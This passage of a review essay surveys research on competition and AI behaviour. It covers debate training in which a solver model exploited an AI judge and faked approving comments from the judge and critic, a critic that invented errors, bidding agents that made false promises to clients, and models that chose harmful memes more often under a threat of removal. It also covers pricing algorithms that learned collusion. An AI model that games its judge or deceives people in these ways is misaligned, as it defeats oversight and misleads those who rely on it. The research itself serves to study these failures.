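| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, with the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with checked answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge and training with checked answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate. When Alice trained alone, its accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising, because the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. Debate's stability matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

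On one problem, the judge accepted a wrong answer from Alice. A boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon, and counting those cases gives 704. Alice's solution also included made-up comments in which Bob found no flaws and the judge approved. By the time Alice was 30% of the way through training alone, about 90% of solutions impersonated the judge or Bob.

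A critic can change which strategies training rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 90% of Alice's correct solutions and 80% of her persuasive wrong ones. She then gets only 0.1 more reward on average for a correct solution than for a persuasive wrong one. If Bob's critiques lower the acceptance rates to 85% and 40%, the difference rises to 0.45, which gives Alice a much stronger incentive to do real mathematics instead of bluffing.

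Bob had no such reason to be honest, because its reward rose whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. One version of the instructions told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both. It often pointed to steps that Alice really had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Debate therefore worked only after the researchers restricted Bob's critiques.

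Some of the benefit may also come from slower training. To keep the debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut each update to a quarter of its size, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Alice might also have taken longer to fool the judge if trained alone at that pace. Slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak, but the peak is only about two points higher, and the comparison pools three runs of Alice alone with four debates that used different word limits or instructions. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar 2026 project by Wells and others found that debate made the solutions more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

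Kenton and colleagues also tried something very close to the contests in *Moloch's Bargain*. They showed the judge two solutions by the same model and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. Seeking the judge's approval led to reward hacking even when the judge assessed one solution at a time, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster when two solutions competed and neither could criticise the other. This was a preliminary experiment in mathematics, so it can't settle what happened with sales pitches, but it is the closest thing to the missing control.

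### Instructions to deceive

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. At first, Alice mostly did as it was told, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution, it remarked that it had forgotten to give a wrong answer. But the judge still rewarded answers it believed were correct, and as training went on, Alice stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. Its highest accuracy came close to that of an Alice with ordinary instructions, both alone and in debate.

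Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was easier than constructing an error the judge would miss. Alice also abandoned the instruction when it trained alone, so competition with Bob was not essential. When training alone, Alice later began to exploit the judge without being told to, while debate again kept accuracy steadier. The result applies to a model that was only instructed to deceive, and one that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

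The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster when training alone than in a debate. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique further slowed the decline in accuracy and nearly restored it to the level of debates with the stronger judge. But the arguments became worse in other ways. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote accusations in capital letters, and Alice replied in a similar style.

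When the instructions told both players to mislead the weakened judge, training stopped only Alice from doing so. She again learned to solve the problems, but Bob kept inventing errors because the judge often believed them. The two players shared the same weights and learned from the same verdicts, but lying brought more reward in Bob's role than in Alice's. Alice could win honestly by answering correctly, but an honest Bob would usually lose whenever her answer was correct.

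In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob directly for judging whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do so reasonably well. This suggests that its problem was not a lack of mathematical ability. Bob improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

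### Practising on zero-sum games

In other projects, the rules of a game decided the winner, rather than a judge. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a small version of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. One model played both sides, and each side received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would get better at reasoning in general.

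Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so when one model plays both sides, the first player may win even when it plays badly. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a separate running average of the reward for each side in each game, and trained the model only on the difference between each reward and that average. If the first player's average reward is 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

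With the averages in place, practice at the three games improved performance on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, though none of the training involved questions from them:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

"Base" models, which had received little or no training in following instructions, gained the most. Some of what they learned may have been to reason step by step before answering. In the games, the models learned to consider one case at a time and to work out the average result of a bet. They considered cases one at a time just as often in their solutions to mathematics problems, but they worked out average results in only 28% of the solutions, compared with 78% of games.

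Training against an improving opponent also strengthened reasoning more than training against a fixed one. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%. A model in self-play won only about half its games throughout because its opponent improved with it.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from three games to 29 families of games, 26 of them new. A language model wrote the rules of each new game as code, but it could not change the code that awarded rewards. A second model then wrote its own version from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This check guards against a faulty scoring program, which a model in training might learn to exploit.

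Li and colleagues trained their models in two stages, so the effect of competition can be measured separately. First, the models imitated games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning through self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger player's reasoning, and only 2.4 points came from competing for a reward. When the model copied the moves without the reasoning, its score fell to 28.8%. For one of the four models they tested, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, ordinary reasoning problems worked better than games.

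Neither project measured honesty or behaviour towards rivals outside the games. The closest result is in SPIRAL, where Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0% in Truth and Deception, a game it had not practised. Much of the gain probably came from learning to play any text game competently rather than from learning to lie. A version trained only on noughts and crosses won 79.9% of the time at Truth and Deception, and the developer's ordinary instruction-following version won 75.5%. In Pig Dice, another unfamiliar game, the base model's win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%.

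The trading game would be well suited to testing for changes in attitude. A trade normally benefits both sides, but in these games one player has to beat the other. If the player whose goods gain more in value wins, a trade that gives A 2 points and B 5 will make A lose, although both gain. Researchers could take models from before and after this training and let them trade without a winner or loser, each keeping whatever it gained. If the trained models refused more mutually beneficial trades than the earlier models did, they would still be competing in a setting that no longer rewarded it.

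### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in whether another player loses when the model wins, what a message must do to win, and how well the judge can detect false messages.

| Training | Does another player lose? | What wins | What can catch a false claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, speeches and posts | Yes, the other message | Pleasing an audience | Nothing, unless the audience happens to know | Harmful content usually rose |
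| Alice alone | No | Convincing a judge | The judge's own mathematics | Accuracy peaked, then fell |
| Two solutions compared | Yes, the other solution | Convincing a judge more than the other solution does | The judge's own mathematics | The model exploited the judge even faster |
| Debate | Yes, Bob | Convincing a judge despite a critic | The judge and Bob | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Zero-sum games | Yes, the other side | Winning under fixed rules | The game program, for moves and results | Reasoning improved, with honesty untested |

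Whether another player loses is a poor predictor of whether Alice exploits the judge. Alice exploited the judge even with no rival. It exploited the judge faster when two solutions competed but much less when it had to face Bob, although both arrangements reward one side at the other's expense.

The loss also falls on people outside the contest. A customer who buys a case falsely advertised as silicone loses out, but that loss never lowered the model's reward. It would have if customers could have checked the case and returned it. Who bears the loss therefore matters mainly when someone can discover it and feed it back into the reward.

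The judge's ability to verify claims explains more of the pattern and has the most direct experimental support. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge but kept the problems and the model the same, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner. A second round of argument gave the judge more information and offset much of this effect. Verification also helps explain why Alice and Bob behaved differently, since the judge could often confirm a correct solution but could not reliably recognise an invented criticism.

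A judge that cannot detect lies does not always reward them. Llama invented fewer figures on social media as its posts became more popular, although its audience could not check the articles. To earn a reward, a false claim must make a message more appealing as well as escape detection. How often this happens depends on the audience's tastes and on what the model already tended to write.

An experiment could test this explanation more directly by keeping the sales contest and changing what the customers know. One group would see only the two pitches, as before. A second group would also see the original product description and be told to reject any pitch that contradicted or added to it. In a third group, each seller could read the other's pitch and point out one false claim. If misrepresentation rose only in the first group, rivalry between the sellers could not be the cause, since all three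 groups would have the same contest and reward for winning. If it also rose in the third group but not in the second, the sellers would probably have learned to make false accusations that the customers could not check.

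## Language models placed in a competition without training

Researchers can also put a trained model into a contest without training it further, so its weights don't change. They describe the stakes in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A model that wins a round receives no reward in the sense used so far, and at most is told about the win in its next prompt.

A language model with weights θ writes a message *m* with probability

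π_θ(m | p)

where *p* is the prompt. Training changes θ, which can alter the model's response to every later prompt. The experiments in this section change only *p*. If a model boasts after reading that losers will disappear, the result shows how a model with that particular training responds to those words. It does not show whether rewarding the model for winning would make it boast more, or whether the boasting would continue once the words were gone.

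An objective in a prompt, unlike a reward function, affects behavior only through how the model interprets it. An instruction to win may lead the model to draw on whatever it has learned about salespeople, debaters or chess players.

### One game under three instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, kept the game the same and changed the instruction. Two copies of the model Kimi-K2 played each other by writing short programs. In each match, the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's code. After each match, both models saw the scores and the opponent's program, then wrote new programs. The researchers made ten runs of ten matches each.

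Every model's objective was to maximise its final score. One version of the instructions added only that the model should improve and defend its own score. A second told the model to be as cooperative as possible and not to deceive or harm its opponent, though it could defend itself. A third allowed the model to mislead its opponent, including through the appearance of its code.

The two games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that holds a red coin and a blue coin. Picking up either coin earns 1 point, but taking the coin of the opponent's colour also makes the opponent lose 2. In the earlier notation, where *w* is the value of another agent's point relative to one's own, taking the opponent's coin is worthwhile if 1 − 2*w* is above zero, so *w* must be below 1/2. A player that cares only about its own score (*w* = 0) should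 take every coin it can reach, unless the opponent would retaliate. The cooperative instruction raises *w* but doesn't specify its value.

GPT-4o compared each program with the opponent's previous one and classified the strategy. Models with the cooperative instruction mostly defended against something in the opponent's program, sometimes copied its logic, and rarely tried to exploit it. The plain score-maximisers mixed defence with exploitation. Models allowed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

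The deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types scored best against cooperative opponents, which lost a few points to the other two types.

The reported feints are also uncertain, because GPT-4o judged them from each model's private plan as well as its code, and so may have recorded feints that the opponent could not have seen. In one published example, the plan called for a decoy function that would look like a naive strategy, with misleading comments to hide the real one, but the finished program contains neither the decoy nor any comments.

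In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten matches as the models settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating can serve a player's own interest in this game. Each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Over ten rounds against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 14. Defecting only in the last round would earn 32, so there is still some incentive to defect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that models tended to cooperate over several rounds. Putting models in a competitive game therefore does not reliably make them hostile, although Tit for Tat is so famous that they may have been reproducing it from their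 training data.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which instruction would spread if agents with above-average scores multiplied. They used a standard model from evolutionary game theory, which in its usual form is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx]

Here xᵢ is the share of the population with instruction *i*, and the matrix A holds the average score of each type against each other type. The bracketed term is type *i*'s score minus the population's average. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could be stable. The calculation doesn't change any model's weights, so it describes which instructions would survive, not what the models would learn.

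### A debate whose loser disappears

The instructions in that experiment named the behaviour that later appeared, such as misleading an opponent. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the prompt describes only the stakes. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on the same task and read each other's proposals after every round. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner, and stated that the losing agent would "receive no benefits" and be removed from the platform. The prompt also instructed the models to put the task first.

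A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 4 for boasting, inflammatory tone and aggression. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers for the search questions and the average truth score of the checked claims for the other tasks. The best possible score in that column is 1.

| Task | Debate | Boasting | Inflammatory tone | Aggression | Accuracy or factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
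| Difficult search questions | Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| | Competitive | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| | Competitive | 2.62 | 0.28 | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| | Competitive | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

The models boasted and attacked each other more in all three tasks, especially in the two without a single correct answer. Factuality fell sharply in those two tasks, while accuracy on the search questions fell only slightly. Debates drifted from their topic more often in every task except the research proposals, where the share that drifted fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

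Some of the increase in aggression comes from how the researchers defined it. Their scoring guide counts personal insults as aggression, but also descriptions of a rival's ideas as incomplete or inferior. A debater that believes only one proposal can win has to explain why the others are worse, which raises its aggression score even if the criticism is fair. The drop in factuality is harder to explain this way, because the researchers measured factuality by checking claims against search results.

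In the basic version, no judge commented on the proposals, so the stakes existed only in the prompt. When the researchers added a judge that assessed the quality of each proposal, scores for boasting and aggression fell in all three tasks, but accuracy on the search questions also fell, from 0.20 to 0.10. A judge that always favoured the same debater increased flattery instead.

In another version, the debaters voted to eliminate one of the group. The models wrote milder proposals when elimination was real than when it was only threatened in the prompt. Boasting fell from 1.80 to 1.03 and aggression from 1.17 to 0.69. The models may have expressed some of their hostility through the votes instead. Their explanations for their votes scored between 1.33 and 1.59 for aggression, and over three rounds the models increasingly condemned others to protect themselves.

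The competitive prompt combined a zero-sum game, a single winner, an evaluator and the threat of removal. Ma and colleagues did not test these elements separately, so the comparison cannot show whether the models were responding to having rivals or to the threat.

### Bidding for a contract

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, make the stronger claim that competition leads models to develop deception by themselves. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two models bid for a contract. Each bidder knew the client's requirements and had a private profile of what it could really offer, while the client saw only the bidders' messages. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared the messages with the private profiles.

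In a published example, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly offer what the client wants, and the client's prompt includes the question of whether each bidder has explicitly promised to meet the requirements. An honest bidder therefore starts at a disadvantage, and the client cannot detect a false promise.

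In the single-turn test, each bidder sent one message without seeing its rival's. Even when the prompt only asked bidders to highlight their strengths and be persuasive, the auditor found false claims in at least 84% of sessions for each of the six models. When the prompt explicitly allowed the models to misrepresent themselves, they did so in 90% to 98% of sessions.

The researchers then let each model reflect on a session, including whether it had won and what the client thought, and rewrite its strategy once. The next table gives the results before and after this revision for models without explicit permission to deceive:

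| Model | Sessions with deception | False claims per session | Bids won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 6% → 48% |
| Grok 4 | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 4% → 36% |

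Deception increased only slightly in every row because it had little room to increase. Wins rose far more, and the few extra false claims probably explain little of that rise. The starting win rates are also puzzling. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the tests with several turns. In the single-turn test without permission to deceive, they add up to 12% at most, which Ying and colleagues do not explain. After the revision, all six models still won less often than the 50% expected from an even chance.

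In a study whose title ends with "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins", Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Testing for this would require many generations in which honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones, because a single revision can show only how bidders first change.

A smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models included prompts that encouraged either honesty or deception during the revision. Gemini won all its bids when advised to compete honestly, but this is weak evidence against the idea that deception wins, because its bids still contained false claims. Gemini and Kimi made about 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after this advice, compared with about 3.7 after a neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as more intense rhetoric, although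 their measure counts false claims. The experiment also explicitly permitted the models to misrepresent themselves, which conflicted with the advice to be honest.

Every bidder in every version had a rival, so the study cannot show that competition produced the deception. Most of the deception was present before the models had learned anything from a contest. A model playing a salesperson with an unsuitable product and a client who cannot check its claims might lie as often if it were the only bidder. The experiment does show that models readily misrepresent themselves under these conditions, and that one round of feedback makes them do so slightly more. The client, like the customers in *Moloch's Bargain*, saw only the pitches.

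Bidders still made false claims when they could question each other. In tests with several turns and no explicit permission to deceive, these claims appeared in 80% to 92% of sessions. A rival could challenge a promise but could not see the private profile that would disprove it, whereas the critic in the mathematics debates could point to a mistake in the solution itself.

### A threat without a rival

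*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat of removal on models that had no competitors. A model played an investor who reads about a real event, chooses a meme about it and posts it to an online community. Successful posts earned points called karma. The options included harmless jokes, factual graphics and harmful memes, such as attacks on a protected group or calls for violence. The prompt warned that moderators might remove harmful posts.

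In the normal condition, the models chose harmful memes in 26% to 79% of rounds. In the other condition, the prompt set a high karma target and told the model that missing it meant removal from the simulation. It also blamed the model for a history of losses. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this condition, by an average of 14.8 percentage points.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers introduced the elements one at a time for three of the models. The figures are changes from the normal condition in percentage points:

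| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High target | +6.7 | +9.6 | +11.5 |
| Target and threat of removal | +16.7 | +34.6 | +36.5 |
| Target, threat and past losses | −2.8 | +34.6 | +11.5 |
| Target, threat, losses and blame | +6.7 | +34.6 | +11.5 |

The threat of removal had the largest effect, although no rival stood to gain from it. The threat, rather than the presence of other debaters, may therefore have caused much of the hostility in the Hunger Game Debate. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies measured different behaviour in different models.

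Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models posted at the same time and knew each other's karma. Six of them chose harmful memes more often than they had alone in the normal condition, and four chose them less often. For example, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 45.5% to 62.5%, while GPT-5.1's fell from 39.1% to 21.7%. The average across the ten models rose from about 43% to 46%, compared with 58% for models that faced the survival threat alone. The tournament thus had a smaller and less consistent effect than the threat. It also reduced the karma of models that chose the same community in the same round, so the results do not isolate the effect of having rivals.

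### Role-play and the wording of the prompt

A model given a description of an elimination contest may continue the text by playing the part of a ruthless contestant. If so, the results show how the model predicts such a character would act. Several findings support this explanation.

After each debate in the Hunger Game study, the researchers gave every model the full record and asked it to explain its conduct. They asked once after telling the model that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost. The record was the same both times, but the explanations changed:

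| Model | Assigned outcome | Blamed the rules for its competitiveness | Blamed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Won | 7.0% | 61.4% |
| | Lost | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 | Won | 3.5% | 70.2% |
| | Lost | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Won | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| | Lost | 1.8% | 98.2% |

A model's account of why it competed thus depended heavily on the role it had just been given, which makes these accounts poor evidence of a motive. The answers also changed with group size. As losers in groups of four, all four models accepted their punishment at least 98% of the time. In groups of ten, they accepted it no more than 8% of the time and usually named another debater as more deserving.

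The bidding models gave similar explanations. When asked about its deception, Qwen replied, "I am strictly following the system instructions to win the negotiation". This is consistent with the model obeying its prompt, but it is again the model's own account. The meme market provided a more informative test, in which the researchers told three models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves. Harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points, when they should have fallen if the models had been making them to save themselves. The models may have been pursuing the task on behalf of whoever had assigned it.

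Behaviour that comes from role-play can still cause harm. A client who signs a contract because of a false promise loses the same money whether the bidding model had the goal of winning or was playing a character who did. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do, since a model that is playing a part may behave differently when the prompt gives it another one.

Small changes in wording also changed the size of the effect. Adding a history of losses to the survival prompt cut Qwen3-32B's increase in harmful choices from 36.5 points to 11.5, although a losing record would seem to make the model's position more desperate. Repeating an experiment could change the size almost as much. Under the complete survival prompt, GPT-5.1's harmful choices rose by 21.7 points in the main experiment but by only 6.7 in the later test of the separate elements. The effect had the same direction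 in all ten models, and given this much variation, that direction is more reliable than the size of the effect in any one model.

Models also reacted differently to the same prompt. In the Hunger Game essays, Claude Opus 4 became the most inflammatory debater, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most. These differences must therefore come from how developers built and trained the models.

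### How far to trust the automated judges

Mistakes by the automated judges probably don't explain all these results. Ying and colleagues had two human experts review 50 sessions. The experts' choice of winner matched GPT-4o's in 96% of them, and they largely agreed about which turns contained deception (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). The auditor had a relatively easy task because it could compare each promise with the bidder's private profile. Boasting and inflammatory tone can't be checked this way, so the Hunger Game scores depend more on the judge's own standards.

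Every bidder was trying to persuade the same client, GPT-4o, and a strategy that works on GPT-4o may not work on a buyer who asks for references. The experts' agreement with GPT-4o doesn't remove this concern, because they also saw only what the bidders had written.

The researchers sorted the memes into categories beforehand, so counting the harmful choices in the meme market did not require a judge of this kind. Their measure of whether models admitted the harm is weaker, because it searched each model's stated reasoning for words from a fixed list, such as terms for risk. By this measure, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk in 100% of its harmful choices under normal conditions and 43% under the survival threat. Nine of the ten models changed in the same direction. However, a model could have expressed the same concern in words that were not on the list, and a model that did write less about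 harm may still have recognised it.

### Motives in the prompt and motives in the weights

The meme market shows that a prompted model and a trained agent can respond differently to the same payoffs. Sakib and colleagues set the karma so that harmful memes, after accounting for removals, earned less on average than the alternatives. The models did not know the exact rules and apparently expected provocative posts to earn well. Nine of the ten tournament models would have earned more karma by replacing their harmful choices with good jokes.

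Reinforcement learning would tend to correct this mistake, but these models could adjust only by drawing conclusions from the text they were given, and they mostly did not. Under the survival threat, they chose harmful memes at an elevated rate from the first round, and for almost every model the rate showed no clear trend after that.

Sakib and colleagues also report that tournament models chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 34.5% of rounds that followed an untouched post. This difference does not show that punishment made the models worse, because models that choose harmful memes more often also have more posts removed. Suppose one model chooses harmful memes 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, regardless of earlier removals, and moderators remove 30% of harmful posts and nothing else. If we pool the two models, harmful choices follow about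 77% of removals and 51% of other rounds. To measure the effect of punishment, the researchers would need to compare each model's choices after removals with the same model's choices after untouched posts.

Feedback changed the bidders' behaviour only by adding a written strategy to their prompts. Anyone can read that strategy, and deleting it restores the original behaviour. El and Zou instead trained their models on winning sales pitches, which changed the models' weights. Those changes persist in every later conversation, even when nobody mentions a competitor.

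## Pricing algorithms, commercial games and laboratory incidents

When software sets a station's petrol prices, real drivers pay them, and the station competes with whichever others are nearby. But outsiders usually cannot retrain the software with a different reward, and may not even know whether it learns.

Researchers therefore use simulations to help interpret their observations. In the best-known pricing simulation, sellers that were each rewarded only for their own profit learned to cooperate at their customers' expense.

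### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices based on both programs' prices from the period before, then received its own firm's profit as its reward.

A unit cost 1 to produce, and the number of units that seller A sold depended on both prices:

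q_A = e^(4(2 − p_A)) / (e^(4(2 − p_A)) + e^(4(2 − p_B)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. If both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. The monopoly price, about 1.92, gives them the largest combined profit. The formula gives these profits per period:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
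|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

If these were the only two prices, the sellers would face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging 1.92 means cooperating and charging 1.47 means defecting. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.92, the sellers together gain about 0.23. Customers lose about 0.39 by the standard measure for this type of demand, but neither seller's reward includes that loss.

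Calvano and colleagues measured cooperation by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is a seller's average profit after training, πᴺ its profit at the competitive price and πᴹ its profit at the monopoly price. Two sellers that shared one team reward would do best at Δ = 1 (100%), so Δ measures how close sellers with separate rewards come to that result. Over a wide range of learning and exploration settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it averaged 85% over 1,000 runs, a profit of about 0.32 compared with 0.22 at the competitive price.

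A program that had never discovered the benefits of a price cut would keep its price high even without cooperating. To test for cooperation, Calvano and colleagues took trained programs and forced one of them to undercut the other for a single period. The other program responded by lowering its own price, for example to about 1.54 on average when both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had undercut its rival earned less profit than if it had left its price alone, typically 3–4% less after discounting future profits.

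Two further tests support the idea that this threat kept prices high. Programs with no memory of previous prices could not respond to a price cut, and they earned little more than the competitive profit. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future losses count for much less, cut the profit gain from 85% to 16%. Each seller's reward was its own profit in every test, so cooperation depended on whether a seller could punish its rival and how much weight the rival gave to future profit.

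Cooperation also weakened in more complicated markets. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When an additional seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable.

When Calvano and colleagues also gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain immediately fell to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its earlier level. The programs had therefore learned mostly how to coordinate with one particular partner, rather than how to keep prices high with any competitor.

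### Other algorithms and faster learning

The programs learned slowly. Each had to estimate the value of 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations, a total of 3,375 estimates, and it updated only one estimate per period. With one typical choice of settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years if each period lasted an hour. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But the test with new partners suggests that much of the coordination learned in a simulation would break down against a real rival.

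A more basic objection is that the programs may have stopped experimenting too soon. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute apparent collusion between Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* itself mathematically analyzes sellers that experiment only for a limited time. It derives conditions under which prices remain above the competitive level, and a minimum probability that this happens. In this model, prices stay fixed once experimentation ends, so sellers can go on charging high prices because they no longer try anything else.

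Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak that found high prices even among programs with no memory and no concern for the future, which could not have been deterring each other. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, both programs were responding to each other as profitably as possible in about half of the runs, and the average shortfall was only 0.2% of profit. So the programs had learned well by the end, but more experimentation might still have led them to a different equilibrium.

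Research on newer algorithms has given mixed results. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared the older kind of Q-learning with two neural-network methods, Deep Q-Networks and PPO, in three models of a market with two sellers. The neural-network methods generally settled on prices closer to the competitive level, and high prices were even less likely when one seller used PPO and the other a Deep Q-Network. A neural-network program competing against a trained Q-learning program soon earned more than its opponent.

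Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used the same market as Calvano and colleagues but a faster algorithm called soft actor-critic. Its neural networks treat price as a continuous quantity, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. The algorithm also learns how much to experiment in each situation. The table compares Frick's results with those of 2020:

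| Study | Algorithm | Periods of training | Average profit gain | What happened after a forced price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning | Hundreds of thousands or more | 85% | The cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | About 30% | The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases |
| Frick | PPO | About 5,000 | Over 80% | The rival kept its price high |

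At one period an hour, 50,000 periods would take about six years, so the faster algorithm needs a more realistic amount of time. But it produced much weaker cooperation. The profit gain varied from 10% to 60% between runs and averaged less than the 40% that sellers would get by choosing prices at random.

The 36% figure also needs careful interpretation, because 41% of price cuts were already unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller has little to gain from undercutting a rival whose price is already low, so an unprofitable cut is not always a sign of punishment. In some runs, though, Frick did find sellers defending high prices by punishing price cuts. When undercutting was profitable, the gain was usually tiny, which would make it hard for a learning program to notice. Frick also points out that soft actor-critic maximised average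 profit without discounting, while the test discounted later profits. A program may therefore have failed a test of something it had not been trained to do.

Deng and colleagues found that PPO generally led to prices near the competitive level, but in Frick's simulations it quickly led to high prices. So knowing which algorithm is used is not enough to predict the outcome, and details such as the range of possible prices or the learning settings may matter as much. Frick's PPO sellers also kept their prices high without punishing undercutting. A firm that noticed this would have a good reason to replace its software, because it could undercut its rivals and take their customers at no risk.

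*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, also reports little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. The simulations show that sellers with separate rewards can learn to cooperate, but researchers have to look at actual prices to find out whether this happens in practice.

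### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays for it.

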